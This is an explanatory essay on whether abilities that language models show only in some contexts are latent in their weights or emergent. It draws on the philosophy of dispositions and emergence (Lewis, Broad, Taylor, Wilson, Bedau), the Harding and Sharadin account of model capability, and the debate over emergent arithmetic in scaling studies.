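# Abilities that AI systems show only in some contexts: latent in the parts or new in the whole?

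## What it means for an AI system to have an ability it does not show

A latent ability is one that a system already has but does not show under the conditions tried so far. Researchers often need the idea because AI systems perform unevenly. A system may get a sum wrong, then get it right after someone rewords the question, trains the system a little further or gives it somewhere to keep notes. The change may have brought out an ability the system already had, or it may have created the ability, in which case only the altered system has it. When a model fails a test for a dangerous skill before release, its developer needs to know whether the model lacks the skill or the test failed to reveal it.

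Philosophers argued about unshown abilities long before anyone built such systems, and several of their distinctions carry over with little change.

### Language models, weights and prompts

Most of the AI systems in these disputes are language models. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes them for readers without a technical background. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes the outcome to the next layer. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability.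 To produce a whole answer, the surrounding software repeatedly picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network on the result.

Training sets a model's weights. An algorithm works through a huge body of text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The result is a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions badly. Developers usually then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Fine-tuning changes the weights, whereas a prompt, the text a user gives the model, leaves them unchanged. The same model can therefore do well with one prompt and badly with another.

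### Masks and finks

A glass on a shelf is fragile even though nothing is happening to it. Philosophers call a property of this sort a disposition, because it shows only under certain conditions. The obvious way to define one is with an "if". Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, sets out this "simple conditional analysis", which comes to the following:

At time t, x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x would give r if it met s at t.

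Lewis thought the definition false and credited the philosopher C. B. Martin with refuting it. Two kinds of counterexample have lasted, masks and finks. A mask blocks a disposition's effect but leaves the disposition in place. A glass packed in styrofoam does not break when struck, yet nobody would say that the packing makes the glass itself less fragile. A fink removes the disposition as soon as something tests it. Lewis's everyday example is a live wire on a fast circuit-breaker. The wire is disposed to electrocute whoever touches it, but the touch trips the breaker, which stops the current before it can electrocute anyone.

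A fink can also work in reverse, giving an object a disposition only when someone tests for it, and this case is more troublesome for AI. Suppose a dead wire is connected to a device that switches the current on when someone touches the wire. Anyone who tests the wire will get a shock and conclude that it was already live, though the test made it live. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, add the mimic, such as a concrete block wired to an explosive, which would shatter if someone struck it even though it is sturdy. A researcher who fine-tunes a model to find out what it can do risks the same mistake as the person testing the wire, because the fine-tuning may create the ability. A prompt that gives away the answer is closer to the case of the concrete block, since the model can respond correctly without having the ability.

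Lewis's repair rests on two ideas. He held that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, whatever their surroundings. If a sorcerer watches over one glass from a production line, ready to make it unbreakable the moment anything hits it, that glass is still as fragile as the others. He also held that a disposition has a causal basis, which for fragility is some property of the glass that would join with the blow to cause the breaking, provided the glass kept the property long enough. The first idea implies that two copies of a language model with the same weights have the same dispositions, however different their prompts. The second is a reason to look inside the network for the property that would help cause the behaviour, instead of relying on test results alone.

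### Two meanings of "latent"

Masks raise the same problem for abilities. In Vetter and Jaster's example, a person who can do a handstand does not lose that ability when she is drunk or on a rocking boat, even though she would fall over if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes specific abilities from general ones. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with her racquet has the specific ability to serve, because nothing prevents her from doing so. She has only the general ability when she is miles from any court, without a racquet or ball. A model whose weights suffice for a task, but whose prompt is badly suited to it, is in much the same position as the player without a racquet.

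An older ambiguity does more damage. In *On the Soul*, Aristotle noticed that people call a man "a knower" on different grounds. They may mean only that he is human, and humans can acquire knowledge. They may mean that he has learned grammar and could use it now if nothing outside him interfered, even though he is thinking of something else. Or they may mean that he is using it at this moment. Aristotle's early work, according to *Potentiality in Aristotle's Psychology and Ethics*, had distinguished only between possessing knowledge and using it; he added the mere capacity to acquire it in *On the Soul*. Someone might call Finnish "latent" both in an infant in Lisbon, who can learn it, and in a silent Finn, who already knows it.

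The infant must be taught before she can use the ability, and the teaching changes what she is like. The Finn needs only an occasion to use it. Aristotle thought it wrong to call such use an alteration, just as it would be absurd to say that a builder is altered when he builds a house. He adds that what leads from having knowledge to using it "ought not to be called teaching but something else".

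Much of the disagreement about AI systems comes from switching between these meanings. A network with random weights may be able to learn addition, and in that sense addition is latent in it, as Finnish is in the infant. Nobody disputes this. The claim worth arguing about is that a network already has what it needs to add and lacks only the occasion to do so. Aristotle's examples are the two extremes, and fine-tuning can fall anywhere between them. If a model adds correctly after a hundred extra examples, it may have learned to add from them, or it may have learned only to answer the sum instead of writing more sums like it, and the number of examples alone isn't enough to tell which.

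### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists make a related distinction between competence and performance, which goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is the underlying capacity, and performance is what a subject does on a given occasion, including the effects of anything that gets in the way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the two differ. A false-belief test asks a subject to predict what a character with a mistaken belief will do. A base model may be unable to answer in the required format and yet assign a higher probability to the right continuation than to the wrong one. Those probabilities are evidence that the model has the competence, even though it fails the test when graded on its written answers.

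Comparisons with people go wrong for similar reasons. Human participants often get instructions and practice trials, while the model has to answer cold.

A model can also pass a test without having the ability being tested. Millière and Buckner point out that a model may do well on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, because its training text included the questions or something close to them, or because a superficial pattern in the questions happens to correlate with the right answers. A slight change of wording then lowers the score. So a test result alone doesn't establish whether a model has an ability, and a definition of ability has to allow for errors from both passes and fails.

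### Harding and Sharadin: what a model would do if it "tried"

The fullest attempt at such a definition comes from two philosophers, Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They propose that a model can do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". The *Stanford Encyclopedia* reserves the word "ability" for agents, beings that act. But people speak naturally of what an enzyme or a telescope is able to do, and Harding and Sharadin intend their analysis to work whether or not a language model is an agent.

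They define "the model" as the core function, set by the weights and the network's design, that takes in a list of tokens and gives each possible next token a score. They treat the prompt, the rule for picking a token from the scores, and even the program that cuts text into tokens as background conditions, like the lighting when someone inspects a vase. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention, and that elaborate software around a model may justify speaking of a new model.

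The working assumption among engineers, according to Harding and Sharadin, is that a model can do X if there are some background conditions in which it reliably does X. Reliability matters because a program that picked every token at random would occasionally print a correct proof, and no one would credit it with mathematical ability. This definition allows for abilities that a particular prompt masks, since other prompts may reveal them. But it can also credit a model with an ability it lacks, when the model gets the right answers some other way. BERT, an early language model, scored highly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely because it treated sentences that shared enough words as following from each other. Its performance fell on examples built to defeat that shortcut. GPT-4, a later and much larger model from OpenAI, did well on a set of questions about cause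 and effect that it had mostly memorised.

The conditional clause excludes such cases. In their full definition, a model is able to do X if and only if there are background conditions in which, reliably across the relevant questions, the model succeeds at X if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. "Trying" is shorthand for that explanation and implies no will or inner effort. They propose testing whether the explanation applies by changing the input and checking that the output changes only when the difference matters to X. A model can pass this test and still be wrong, in which case it tried and failed.

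### The test on two-digit addition

Their example of addition shows how this works. The prompt is "What is 23 + 34?" and the model outputs 57. If the model is adding, its answer will change when 23 is replaced with 24, but not when the question is reworded to ask for the sum of 23 and 34. If an instruction before the question tells the model to output 57 whatever anyone asks, the answer is still correct, but it does not change when 23 becomes 24, so the model was not trying to add. If the instruction is to output a random number between 50 and 60, the model may output 57 by luck, but it will probably give a different number when the plus sign is replaced with the word "plus".

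When applying the two-part test, the evaluator has to make changes that alter the right answer and not just the question, since a perfect adder gives 57 for both 23 + 34 and 24 + 33. A model that multiplied whenever it met a plus sign would also pass both parts. Its answer to 23 + 34 would be 782, which would become 816 if 23 became 24 and would stay the same if only the wording changed. The evaluator would then wrongly conclude that the model was trying to add and failing every time. Harding and Sharadin reply that the explanation has to be the best one available, and that the evaluator has to look for inputs on which the rival explanations predict different outputs, but this makes the two-part test only a first filter.

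An evaluator asks the model many questions under several sets of background conditions, discards the answers that do not count as attempts, and scores the rest. The model has the ability if it reliably succeeds on its attempts under at least one set of conditions. This score can differ greatly from ordinary accuracy. Suppose a base model receives 100 sums, continues 40 of them with further exercises, and answers the other 60, getting 58 right. Its accuracy is 58 per cent overall but about 97 per cent on the sums it attempts. Harding and Sharadin warn that the verdict weakens as more answers are discarded. They also fix the test for an attempt before looking at the answers, so that an evaluator cannot declare every mistake a non-attempt.

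How reliably a system must succeed to count as having an ability may depend on the ability, and recent measurements suggest that the choice of threshold will often matter. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on problems about what stands in front of or behind what, with each problem presented in two ways. For chains of length up to 128, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were at least 94.0 per cent accurate on the original version, and in at least 87.9 per cent of pairs the two answers were both right or both wrong. At a length of 1,024, accuracy was 77.5 and 76.0 per cent, and agreement had dropped to about 67 per cent for both models. In about a third of the pairs, then, the model solved the problem in one presentation but not in the other. High agreement alone does not show that a model has the ability, because weak models sometimes give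 the same wrong answer to both versions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 seem to have the ability up to a certain length and to lose it gradually beyond that, so saying only that they "can" or "cannot" solve such problems would be inaccurate.

### What the account says about prompts and training

Harding and Sharadin hold that different interventions have different effects. Placing a few solved examples in the prompt mostly gets the model to attempt the right task. Asking it to write out intermediate steps before the answer, called a chain of thought, makes an attempt more likely to succeed. A filter that intercepts harmful outputs masks the model's general ability, which the model keeps even though the product people use does not deliver it.

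Fine-tuning is a harder case. Strictly, they say, it produces a different model, so the tuned model's success does not count as the original's. But if fine-tuning brings out the ability with very little computation compared with the original training, they accept this as indirect evidence that the original model had it. They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of fine-tuning that rewards the answers people prefer. It makes a model far less likely to attempt hate speech, for example, but a clever prompt or a little more training easily reverses this, so the model probably still has the underlying ability.

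Suppose, however, that such training worked perfectly and no prompt could get the model to try. Under the definition, the model might still have the ability, because it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. This seems wrong, since the ability appears to be gone. The same problem arises for humans. Vetter and Jaster note that a woman in a coma cannot raise her arm, although she would raise it if she tried, since she could try only if she were awake. Harding and Sharadin concede the difficulty and offer an amendment from the literature, which requires that some action practically available to the model would lead to success. For a language model, they measure availability by the probability of the outputs that would count as that action. This seems workable, though it makes having an ability a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question.

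They acknowledge two other limits. For some tasks, such as translation, it is hard to find any change to the input that does not matter. Behavioural tests also cannot distinguish two abilities that lead to the same behaviour in every condition, and telling them apart requires examining the inside of the network.

Another weakness is that the definition sets no limit on how much help the prompt can give. It requires only that the model reliably succeed under some prompt, and that prompt could explain column addition step by step. A model that follows the explanation will respond to the numbers and ignore the wording, so it counts as trying to add, and it succeeds. It therefore "can add" by the same standard as a model that needed only the question. Their account is persuasive on what an attempt is, but it does not address how much of the success came from the prompt.

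### "Emergent" in two senses

Writers who believe an ability is new rather than latent often call it emergent. In AI research, this usually means that larger models have the ability, smaller ones lack it, and the smaller models' results could not be used to predict it. In philosophy, a property is emergent if it belongs to a whole and depends on the parts but is new relative to them. These claims are independent, because an ability might appear abruptly as models get larger and still follow from how the network's components work, while one that grew smoothly might not be explainable that way. Millière and Buckner also discuss a looser use of the word, for abilities that arise as by-products of learning to predict text. They add that these abilities often make sense in hindsight given the training data, as when a model trained on thousands of chess games produces plausible moves.

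### Three questions

It is therefore more useful to start by asking what happened between the failure and the success than by asking whether the ability was "really there". Three questions help most in finding this out.

1. Did the weights change? If they did not, then whatever the model itself contributed to the success was in it before, for the reason Lewis gave about duplicates. If they did, the test may have created what it found, like the device that makes a dead wire live.

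2. How much information did the intervention supply? Rough arithmetic helps here. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers and 179 possible sums, so a plain table of all the answers would take some 60,000 bits, or about 7.5 kilobytes. A prompt of five words cannot contain that table, and if it makes a model add correctly across the board, most of what was needed was in the weights. A page of instructions cannot contain the table either, but it can contain the rule. One therefore has to look at what an intervention says as well as how long it is.

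3. Could someone have derived the success from the parts, studied separately? The parts may be components inside one network, or a model and the tools around it. If a researcher who knew each part on its own could have worked out what they would do together, there is little reason to call the ability new in the philosopher's sense. The answer depends on what goes into the description of a part. Anyone who lists "produces this result when combined with the others" among its powers has made the derivation trivial, and philosophers call that difficulty the collapse problem.

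## Table salt: do the parts already have the power of the whole?

Philosophers developed the collapse problem in a debate about chemical compounds, and their usual example is table salt. Sodium is a soft metal that reacts violently with water, and chlorine is a poisonous gas. They combine to form sodium chloride, a white solid that dissolves in water. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who knew everything about the two elements, but had never come across the compound, could have predicted that it would dissolve.

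### Broad's criterion

The British Emergentists were philosophers, from John Stuart Mill in the 1840s onwards, who thought that some wholes obey laws that nobody could derive from the laws of their parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, their view reached its most developed form with Broad, in *The mind and its place in nature* (1925). Fritzman (2024), in *Collapsing Strong Emergence's Collapse Problem*, quotes his criterion in full. It concerns a whole whose constituents A, B and C stand in a relation R, and it comes to this:

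- Every whole with the same kinds of constituents in the same kind of relation has certain characteristic properties.
- The constituents can also occur in wholes of other kinds.
- Nobody could deduce the characteristic properties, "even in theory", from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in those other wholes.

Broad accepted that salt's constituents and their arrangement completely determine that it dissolves every time, so emergence in this sense doesn't involve chance. An emergentist about salt claims only that anyone would have to examine salt to find out that it dissolves.

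The other wholes in Broad's example include sodium sulphate, which dissolves easily, and silver chloride, which hardly dissolves at all, so together they don't settle whether salt will dissolve. Broad accepted that a chemist who had watched a dozen more sodium compounds dissolve could make a good guess about salt. He noted that chemists know many such regularities, for instance that compounds with a certain grouping of carbon, oxygen and hydrogen are acidic. But chemists found these regularities by comparing compounds, so anyone who uses them to predict how salt behaves is extrapolating from other compounds rather than deducing the answer from the elements.

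Broad thought that chemistry lacked a general law of composition like the one in mechanics. If two forces pull on a body, the parallelogram law gives their joint effect from the strength and direction of each, even if nobody has tried that pair of forces before. In 1925 no such law let chemists work out the properties of a compound from those of its elements. Broad saw that one could also describe this gap by saying that each element has innumerable "latent" properties, each of which shows only in the presence of a certain other element. On that description, nobody knows all the properties of chlorine until it has been tested with every element it could combine with. He thought it "matters little" which description one chooses, and much of the later debate is about whether he was right.

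To set human limits aside, Broad imagined a mathematical archangel who can do any calculation and see atoms as easily as people see haystacks. If chemistry is mechanistic, all atoms consist of the same few kinds of particle, which obey one set of laws however complicated the whole. The archangel can then deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, a gas with three hydrogen atoms to each nitrogen atom, and that it dissolves readily in water. He can also deduce what ammonia would do to the nose and the nerves, but not how it smells. If chemistry is emergent, even the archangel cannot predict the properties of silver chloride without a sample. Broad left it to scientists to find out which is the case.

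### What quantum chemistry did to the example

Within a few years physicists had developed quantum mechanics and were using it to explain why atoms form bonds, and their explanation went against the emergentists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the decline of British Emergentism from about this time and names quantum chemistry as one of the causes, though it adds that some philosophers have begun to reopen the question.

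In the textbook explanation of why salt dissolves, a sodium atom's one loosely held outer electron moves to a chlorine atom, which has room for one more. This leaves a positively charged sodium ion and a negatively charged chloride ion, and the opposite charges pull the ions together into a crystal. Water molecules are slightly positive at one end and slightly negative at the other, so they gather round the ions. This releases nearly as much energy as it takes to pull the crystal apart, and salt dissolves despite the small shortfall because the ions are more disordered when scattered through the water.

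Electrons and nuclei also have every power in this explanation outside salt. Sodium loses an electron when it enters the compound, but that change follows from the same laws. So if the archangel is allowed to know about the particles inside atoms, salt is a poor example of emergence by Broad's own standard.

The collapse problem is a separate objection that doesn't depend on quantum mechanics. It would apply equally if Broad had been right about the chemistry.

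### The collapse problem, step by step

Several philosophers have raised versions of the problem. Taylor (2022), in *Power emergentism and the collapse problem*, illustrates hers with the solubility of salt.

1. By Broad's criterion, the solubility of salt is emergent only if nobody could deduce it from full knowledge of sodium and chlorine apart from salt.
2. Sodium has the property of yielding a water-soluble compound when it combines with chlorine.
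3. Sodium has this property even when it sits alone in a jar, much as a glass is fragile on its shelf. Full knowledge of sodium therefore includes it.
4. Anyone who knows that sodium has this property can deduce that its compound with chlorine will dissolve.
5. The solubility of salt is therefore not emergent.

Chlorine has a matching property, and the same reasoning applies to any other example. However surprising the behaviour of a whole, each part has the property of producing that behaviour when suitably combined with the rest. The supposedly emergent property "collapses" into the parts. Taylor worries that emergence would then depend on which properties we choose to list for the parts, even though it was meant to be a feature of the world.

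The natural response is to exclude such properties, for instance by ruling that a description of the parts may not mention dispositions. Taylor objects that such a rule needs some motive besides rescuing the example, and that other versions of the problem use properties that are not dispositions. The rule would also exclude most of what chemists know about sodium, such as that it melts at 98 °C and reacts with water, since these are facts about what it would do under certain conditions.

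Fritzman considers two more replies an emergentist might make. The first is that chemists learned what sodium does with chlorine by combining them, so a "deduction" that starts from this fact merely repeats a discovery. The second is that the property in step 2, forming salt, may belong to sodium and chlorine only jointly, just as Whitehead and Russell wrote *Principia Mathematica* together but neither wrote it alone. Defenders of the collapse problem can answer that how an archangel got his knowledge doesn't matter, and that sodium has the property by natural law whether or not any chlorine is nearby. Fritzman expects this exchange to end in stalemate.

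He may be right, because the two sides read Broad's phrase "in isolation" differently. If complete knowledge of sodium in isolation means knowledge of everything it does in isolation, then step 3 fails, since nothing sodium does alone in a jar reveals how it behaves with chlorine. If it means knowledge of everything that is true of the sodium in the jar, step 3 holds. These are the two descriptions that Broad saw little reason to choose between. The choice determines whether solubility counts as emergent under Broad's criterion, though it doesn't affect what will happen in the laboratory.

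### Shoemaker's micro-latent powers

One can also accept that the parts already have the powers and still call the result emergent. In *Kim on Emergence*, Shoemaker (2002) divides the causal powers of fundamental physical particles into two kinds. "Micro-manifest" powers account for what particles do alone or in ordinary combinations. "Micro-latent" powers show only when particles combine in special ways he calls "emergence-engendering". A whole has an emergent property when its structure activates the micro-latent powers of its particles.

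Real salt does not need such powers, so an invented case is clearer. Suppose quantum theory predicted that sodium chloride would not dissolve, but it dissolved anyway because electrons in exactly this arrangement exerted a force found nowhere else. The power would be latent in the parts, since every electron would have it and would exert the force on entering a grain of salt. The solubility would also be emergent in the whole, since no study of electrons in other settings could have predicted it. Both descriptions can be true because "latent" refers to where the power resides, while "emergent" means that the parts show no sign of it elsewhere.

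The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Timothy O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong defend a related view. On this view, these dispositions would be as fundamental as mass or charge, but an observer who had watched the universe before any such combination formed would have "no inkling" of them.

According to the same entry, Paul Humphreys and Gil Santos think instead that basic things can acquire new powers for which they had no prior disposition. It is hard to imagine an experiment that would decide between them and Shoemaker, because on both views the electrons behave normally until they enter the special arrangement and abnormally once they are in it. In a case like this, whether the power was "already there" may only be a question about how to describe the laws of nature, with no further fact about the electrons to discover.

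Whether nature contains any micro-latent powers is a separate question. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin wrote in 1992 that there was "not a scintilla of evidence" for the kind of fundamental novelty that the stronger emergentists want.

### Wilson's weak and strong emergence

In *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Jessica Wilson (2024) defines emergence by comparing lists of powers. She uses "power" in a deliberately thin sense, to mean whatever a feature contributes to what a thing can bring about in given circumstances. A magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic and falls when dropped because it has mass, so the two features give it different powers. Her definitions use S for a feature of a whole and P for the feature of the underlying arrangement on which S depends at that moment.

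- S is weakly emergent from P if S has some of P's powers but not all of them, and has no others. In the language of sets, its powers are a non-empty proper subset of P's.
- S is strongly emergent from P if S has at least one power that is not identical with any power of P.

Having fewer powers makes a feature more independent, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates. A thirsty person reaches for a glass. If her brain state had been slightly different, she would still have been thirsty and would still have reached, so her thirst seems to matter to the reaching in a way that the fine detail of her brain does not. Similarly, the exact arrangement of ions in a grain of salt determines its exact weight and the precise pattern in which it scatters X-rays. The grain's solubility contributes to neither, and the grain would dissolve just as well with a few ions missing.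 Solubility is therefore probably weakly emergent in Wilson's sense. Advances in quantum chemistry would not change that, because weak emergence is compatible with physicalism, the view that physical facts determine everything else.

Strong emergence is incompatible with the principle that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. If the solubility of salt were strongly emergent, some movements of ions into water would lack a sufficient cause among the physical facts about the arrangement. Wilson thinks free will may be a real case of strong emergence, but she finds the existing arguments unsuccessful for most of the other phenomena she considers.

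### Direct and indirect powers

The collapse problem arises again for the strong version. By the laws of nature, any arrangement with P also has S. P can therefore bring about, by way of S, whatever S can, so P seems to have the supposedly new power after all.

Umut Baysan and Wilson replied in 2017 that S has the power directly, while P has it only indirectly, as a precondition for S. They compare this to a chain of causes, in which the first link brings about the last less directly than the links in between do. Taylor answers that a cause in such a chain is more direct because it is closer in time to the effect. P and S exist at the same moment, so something else would have to make one of them more direct, and she cannot find what it is. Baysan and Wilson also draw a comparison with sets and their subsets, on which P has its power in circumstances that do not include S, and S has its power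 in circumstances that do. But P always brings S with it, so P never exercises the power in circumstances without S, and Taylor finds the distinction too weak to prevent the collapse.

Baysan and Wilson also say that the base has only a "lightweight" disposition to produce the emergent feature. Taylor responds by returning to the salt example. She grants that sodium and salt have different dispositions, because sodium must first combine with chlorine. But both dispositions end in the same event, salt dissolving in water, so she concludes that the lower level has the power to produce it.

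This reply is less secure than her others. Philosophers usually distinguish dispositions by their triggers as well as their effects, and by that standard sodium and salt have different powers. But such differences are easy to find. A finished table can hold up a lamp, while a pile of planks must first be made into a table, and nobody wants to call that strong emergence. The salt example also fits Wilson's definition badly. Her P is a feature of the whole arrangement, never of a single constituent, so by the time there is a P, the sodium has already combined with the chlorine. Like the salt, that arrangement needs only water to dissolve.

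A third reply ties powers to the fundamental forces behind them. A power counts as new if the known physical interactions alone do not ground it, even when the base inherits it. Taylor objects that the distinction between physical and non-physical forces now decides by itself which powers are new, so the account of emergence adds nothing. Taylor may be right, but an investigator who uses this account at least knows to look for a force that physics has missed, and salt shows no sign of one.

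Taylor does not claim to have refuted strong emergence, and Fritzman calls the dispute between her and its defenders a likely draw.

### What a bare power leaves unexplained

Taylor's own proposal starts from the feeling that the collapse problem is a cheat. Suppose someone asks why sodium and chlorine form a soluble compound, and the answer is that sodium has the power to form a soluble compound with chlorine. The compound's solubility can be validly deduced from that power, but the deduction doesn't explain it.

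In her account, a property p of a whole is emergent if and only if no explanation is available of why, as a matter of natural necessity, the whole has p whenever components A, B, C and so on combine in relation r. Adding the bare power to the description of sodium does not supply that explanation, because it only restates the regularity that needed explaining as a fact about sodium. As for how much information the added premise supplies, it contains the entire result. The explanation in terms of ions, by contrast, uses charges and energies that appear in many other explanations, and it would have to change if the compound were silver chloride, which hardly dissolves.

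A fuller version of Taylor's definition makes emergence depend on whether an explanation is available to a particular observer. The solubility of salt was emergent for Broad but is not for a chemist today, although salt has not changed. Taylor admits that her account alone does not establish a division in nature between what is emergent and what is not. She notes that one can also ask what no possible observer could explain, and that a missing explanation might sometimes reflect a real gap in nature. Showing this would require a theory of when missing explanations reflect such gaps, which she leaves to further work.

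She applies the account to blue dye dropped into a tank of still water. No one can track the trillions of particles, but the heat equation predicts how the colour will spread. Under Taylor's definition, anyone who calls this pattern emergent must say who lacks an explanation, what sort of explanation they lack, and whether "unavailable" means impossible or just too laborious. For the dye, it seems to mean too laborious.

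### Could the universe hold the deduction?

Fritzman takes another approach to the collapse problem, asking how much a complete description of sodium would have to contain. Sodium and chlorine form only one stable compound in ordinary conditions, but in 2013 Zhang and colleagues predicted others, including NaCl₃, NaCl₇ and Na₃Cl, at pressures of 20 to 200 gigapascals (ordinary air pressure is about a ten-thousandth of a gigapascal). They then made NaCl₃ and Na₃Cl by squeezing salt with extra sodium or chlorine between diamonds. The relation r in the definition of emergence is therefore a variable, and a full account of sodium would have to cover every pressure, every temperature and every other substance that might be present.

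Fritzman argues that getting rid of emergence everywhere would require such an account of everything in combination with everything else. He cites estimates of the information in the visible universe, from about 6 × 10⁸⁰ to 10¹²³ bits, and a calculation that the universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. He thinks the complete account would exceed any such limit, which would make the deductions physically impossible. He concludes that strong emergence is "ubiquitous".

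One objection is that nobody has to carry out the deductions, because the result only has to follow from the facts about the parts. Fritzman replies that those facts alone would contain more information than the universe can hold, and that an archangel exempt from this limit would not be a physical being.

Even so, the argument has two weak points. First, he treats the collapse problem as all or nothing, while conceding that it may succeed in any particular instance. But a general argument can cover every instance without going through them one by one, just as we can prove that every even number is divisible by two without listing them all. Second, he counts the information as if it had to form a table with an entry for every combination. A law can be much shorter than the table of its consequences, as the rule for addition is. In his own example, Zhang and colleagues used algorithms that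 calculate crystal structures to predict the strange chlorides before making any. That is close to what Broad thought an archangel could not do if chemistry were emergent.

### Bedau: derivable, but only by simulation

Fritzman is nevertheless right that a feature can be derivable in principle even when there is no practical way to derive it. Mark Bedau based a definition of emergence on a related distinction in 1997. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a feature of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from earlier facts about the parts, but only by simulation, which means adding up the states of all the parts and working out their interactions step by step. Wilson uses "weak" in a different sense, which depends on the powers a feature has rather than on whether its derivation has a shortcut.

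The Game of Life, a simple mathematical system, shows what he means. It is a grid of square cells, each live or dead, and one rule updates them all at every step. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step. One starting pattern of five live cells takes 1,103 steps to settle. Nobody has a formula for calculating this number from the pattern's shape, and mathematicians have proved that no general method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out.

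Salt and the dye are poor examples of Bedau's kind of emergence. Chemists explain why salt dissolves by comparing energies, without following each ion, and the heat equation describes how the dye spreads without tracking its particles. The five-cell pattern is a good example, though Broad would not have called it emergent, because his archangel could deduce its whole history from the rule. Whether it is emergent on Taylor's account is more debatable. Someone who has run the simulation knows that the pattern settles after 1,103 steps but may still have no idea why it takes so long. If running the steps does not count as an explanation, the property is still emergent for that person, even though they have derived it.

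## Arithmetic that appears when language models grow

Arithmetic is the best-known ability said to emerge as language models get larger. On a graph of test scores against model size, it seems to appear in a jump, but critics have shown that the scoring method can produce such a jump.

The jumps were surprising because so much else about these models is regular. Training lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The loss for a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A probability of 50 per cent gives a loss of 0.69, and 95 per cent gives 0.05. The average loss over a large body of text falls along a smooth curve as developers add weights, data and computation, and they can extend the curve to predict the loss of a model they haven't yet trained.

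### The curves of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected cases in which test scores did not follow such a curve. They define an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they infer from this that it is unpredictable. On their graphs, scores stay at chance until models reach a certain size, then climb well above chance.

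Nobody had trained GPT-3 or LaMDA specifically to do arithmetic. Each model received a "few-shot" prompt, which contains a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one for the model to complete. GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2020, first scored above chance on three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion weights, after training that took 2.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Only the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights and 3.1 × 10²³ training operations, scored above chance on four- and five-digit sums. On a mixed test that also included two-digit multiplication, the scores of Google's LaMDA models stayed close to zero as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at 68 billion weights and about 10²³ operations.

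Wei and colleagues did not think these sizes were fixed. PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance with 62 billion weights on 14 tasks that LaMDA, with 137 billion, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, had failed. They suggest that PaLM may have had better training data, and its design also splits numbers into single digits. A failure at the largest available size can also be misleading. GPT-3 scored at chance on a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be the cause. PaLM kept the same general design and beat chance on that test with 540 billion weights.

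### Five digits, all or nothing

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring could produce such jumps even if the models improved smoothly. An exact-match test gives a point only for a completely correct answer. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. This is about 3 per cent when p is 0.5, 33 per cent when p is 0.8 and 77 per cent when p is 0.95.

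To connect this with size, they assume for illustration that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of weights N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with constants c > 0 and α < 0

The probability of getting one token right is p = exp(−loss(N)), and for an answer of k tokens:

accuracy ≈ p^k

A different score, the token edit distance, counts how many tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. It comes to roughly k(1 − p), which is proportional to the error rate on single tokens. Here is an invented family of models whose loss falls to a third with every tenfold increase in size, tested on five-digit answers:

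| Relative size | Chance of getting a digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.001% | 4.5 |
| 12 | 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 130 | 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 2,900 | 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

On a test of a few hundred sums, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero by exact match, and a researcher might conclude that it could not add at all. But the number of wrong digits falls with each increase in model size. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that errors in different digits are independent. They acknowledge that this is false, and in real addition a missed carry can make several digits wrong at once. They needed only the rough shape of the curve, and it matched the published curves.

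The researchers then tested the explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Exact-match scores on the longer answers showed the familiar jump, but the token edit distance for the same outputs improved smoothly with size. When the researchers generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest model sometimes got the whole answer right, more often than chance would predict. But they tested only four sizes, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion weights, so a jump in that gap could be hard to tell from a gradual rise.

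Schaeffer and colleagues next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks from many researchers. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics produced a jump, and two accounted for more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified by hand. One was exact match, and the other gives a point on a multiple-choice question if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option, so a tiny change in probability can turn a zero into a one. The jumps LaMDA had shown under this second metric disappeared when the team rescored the same tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

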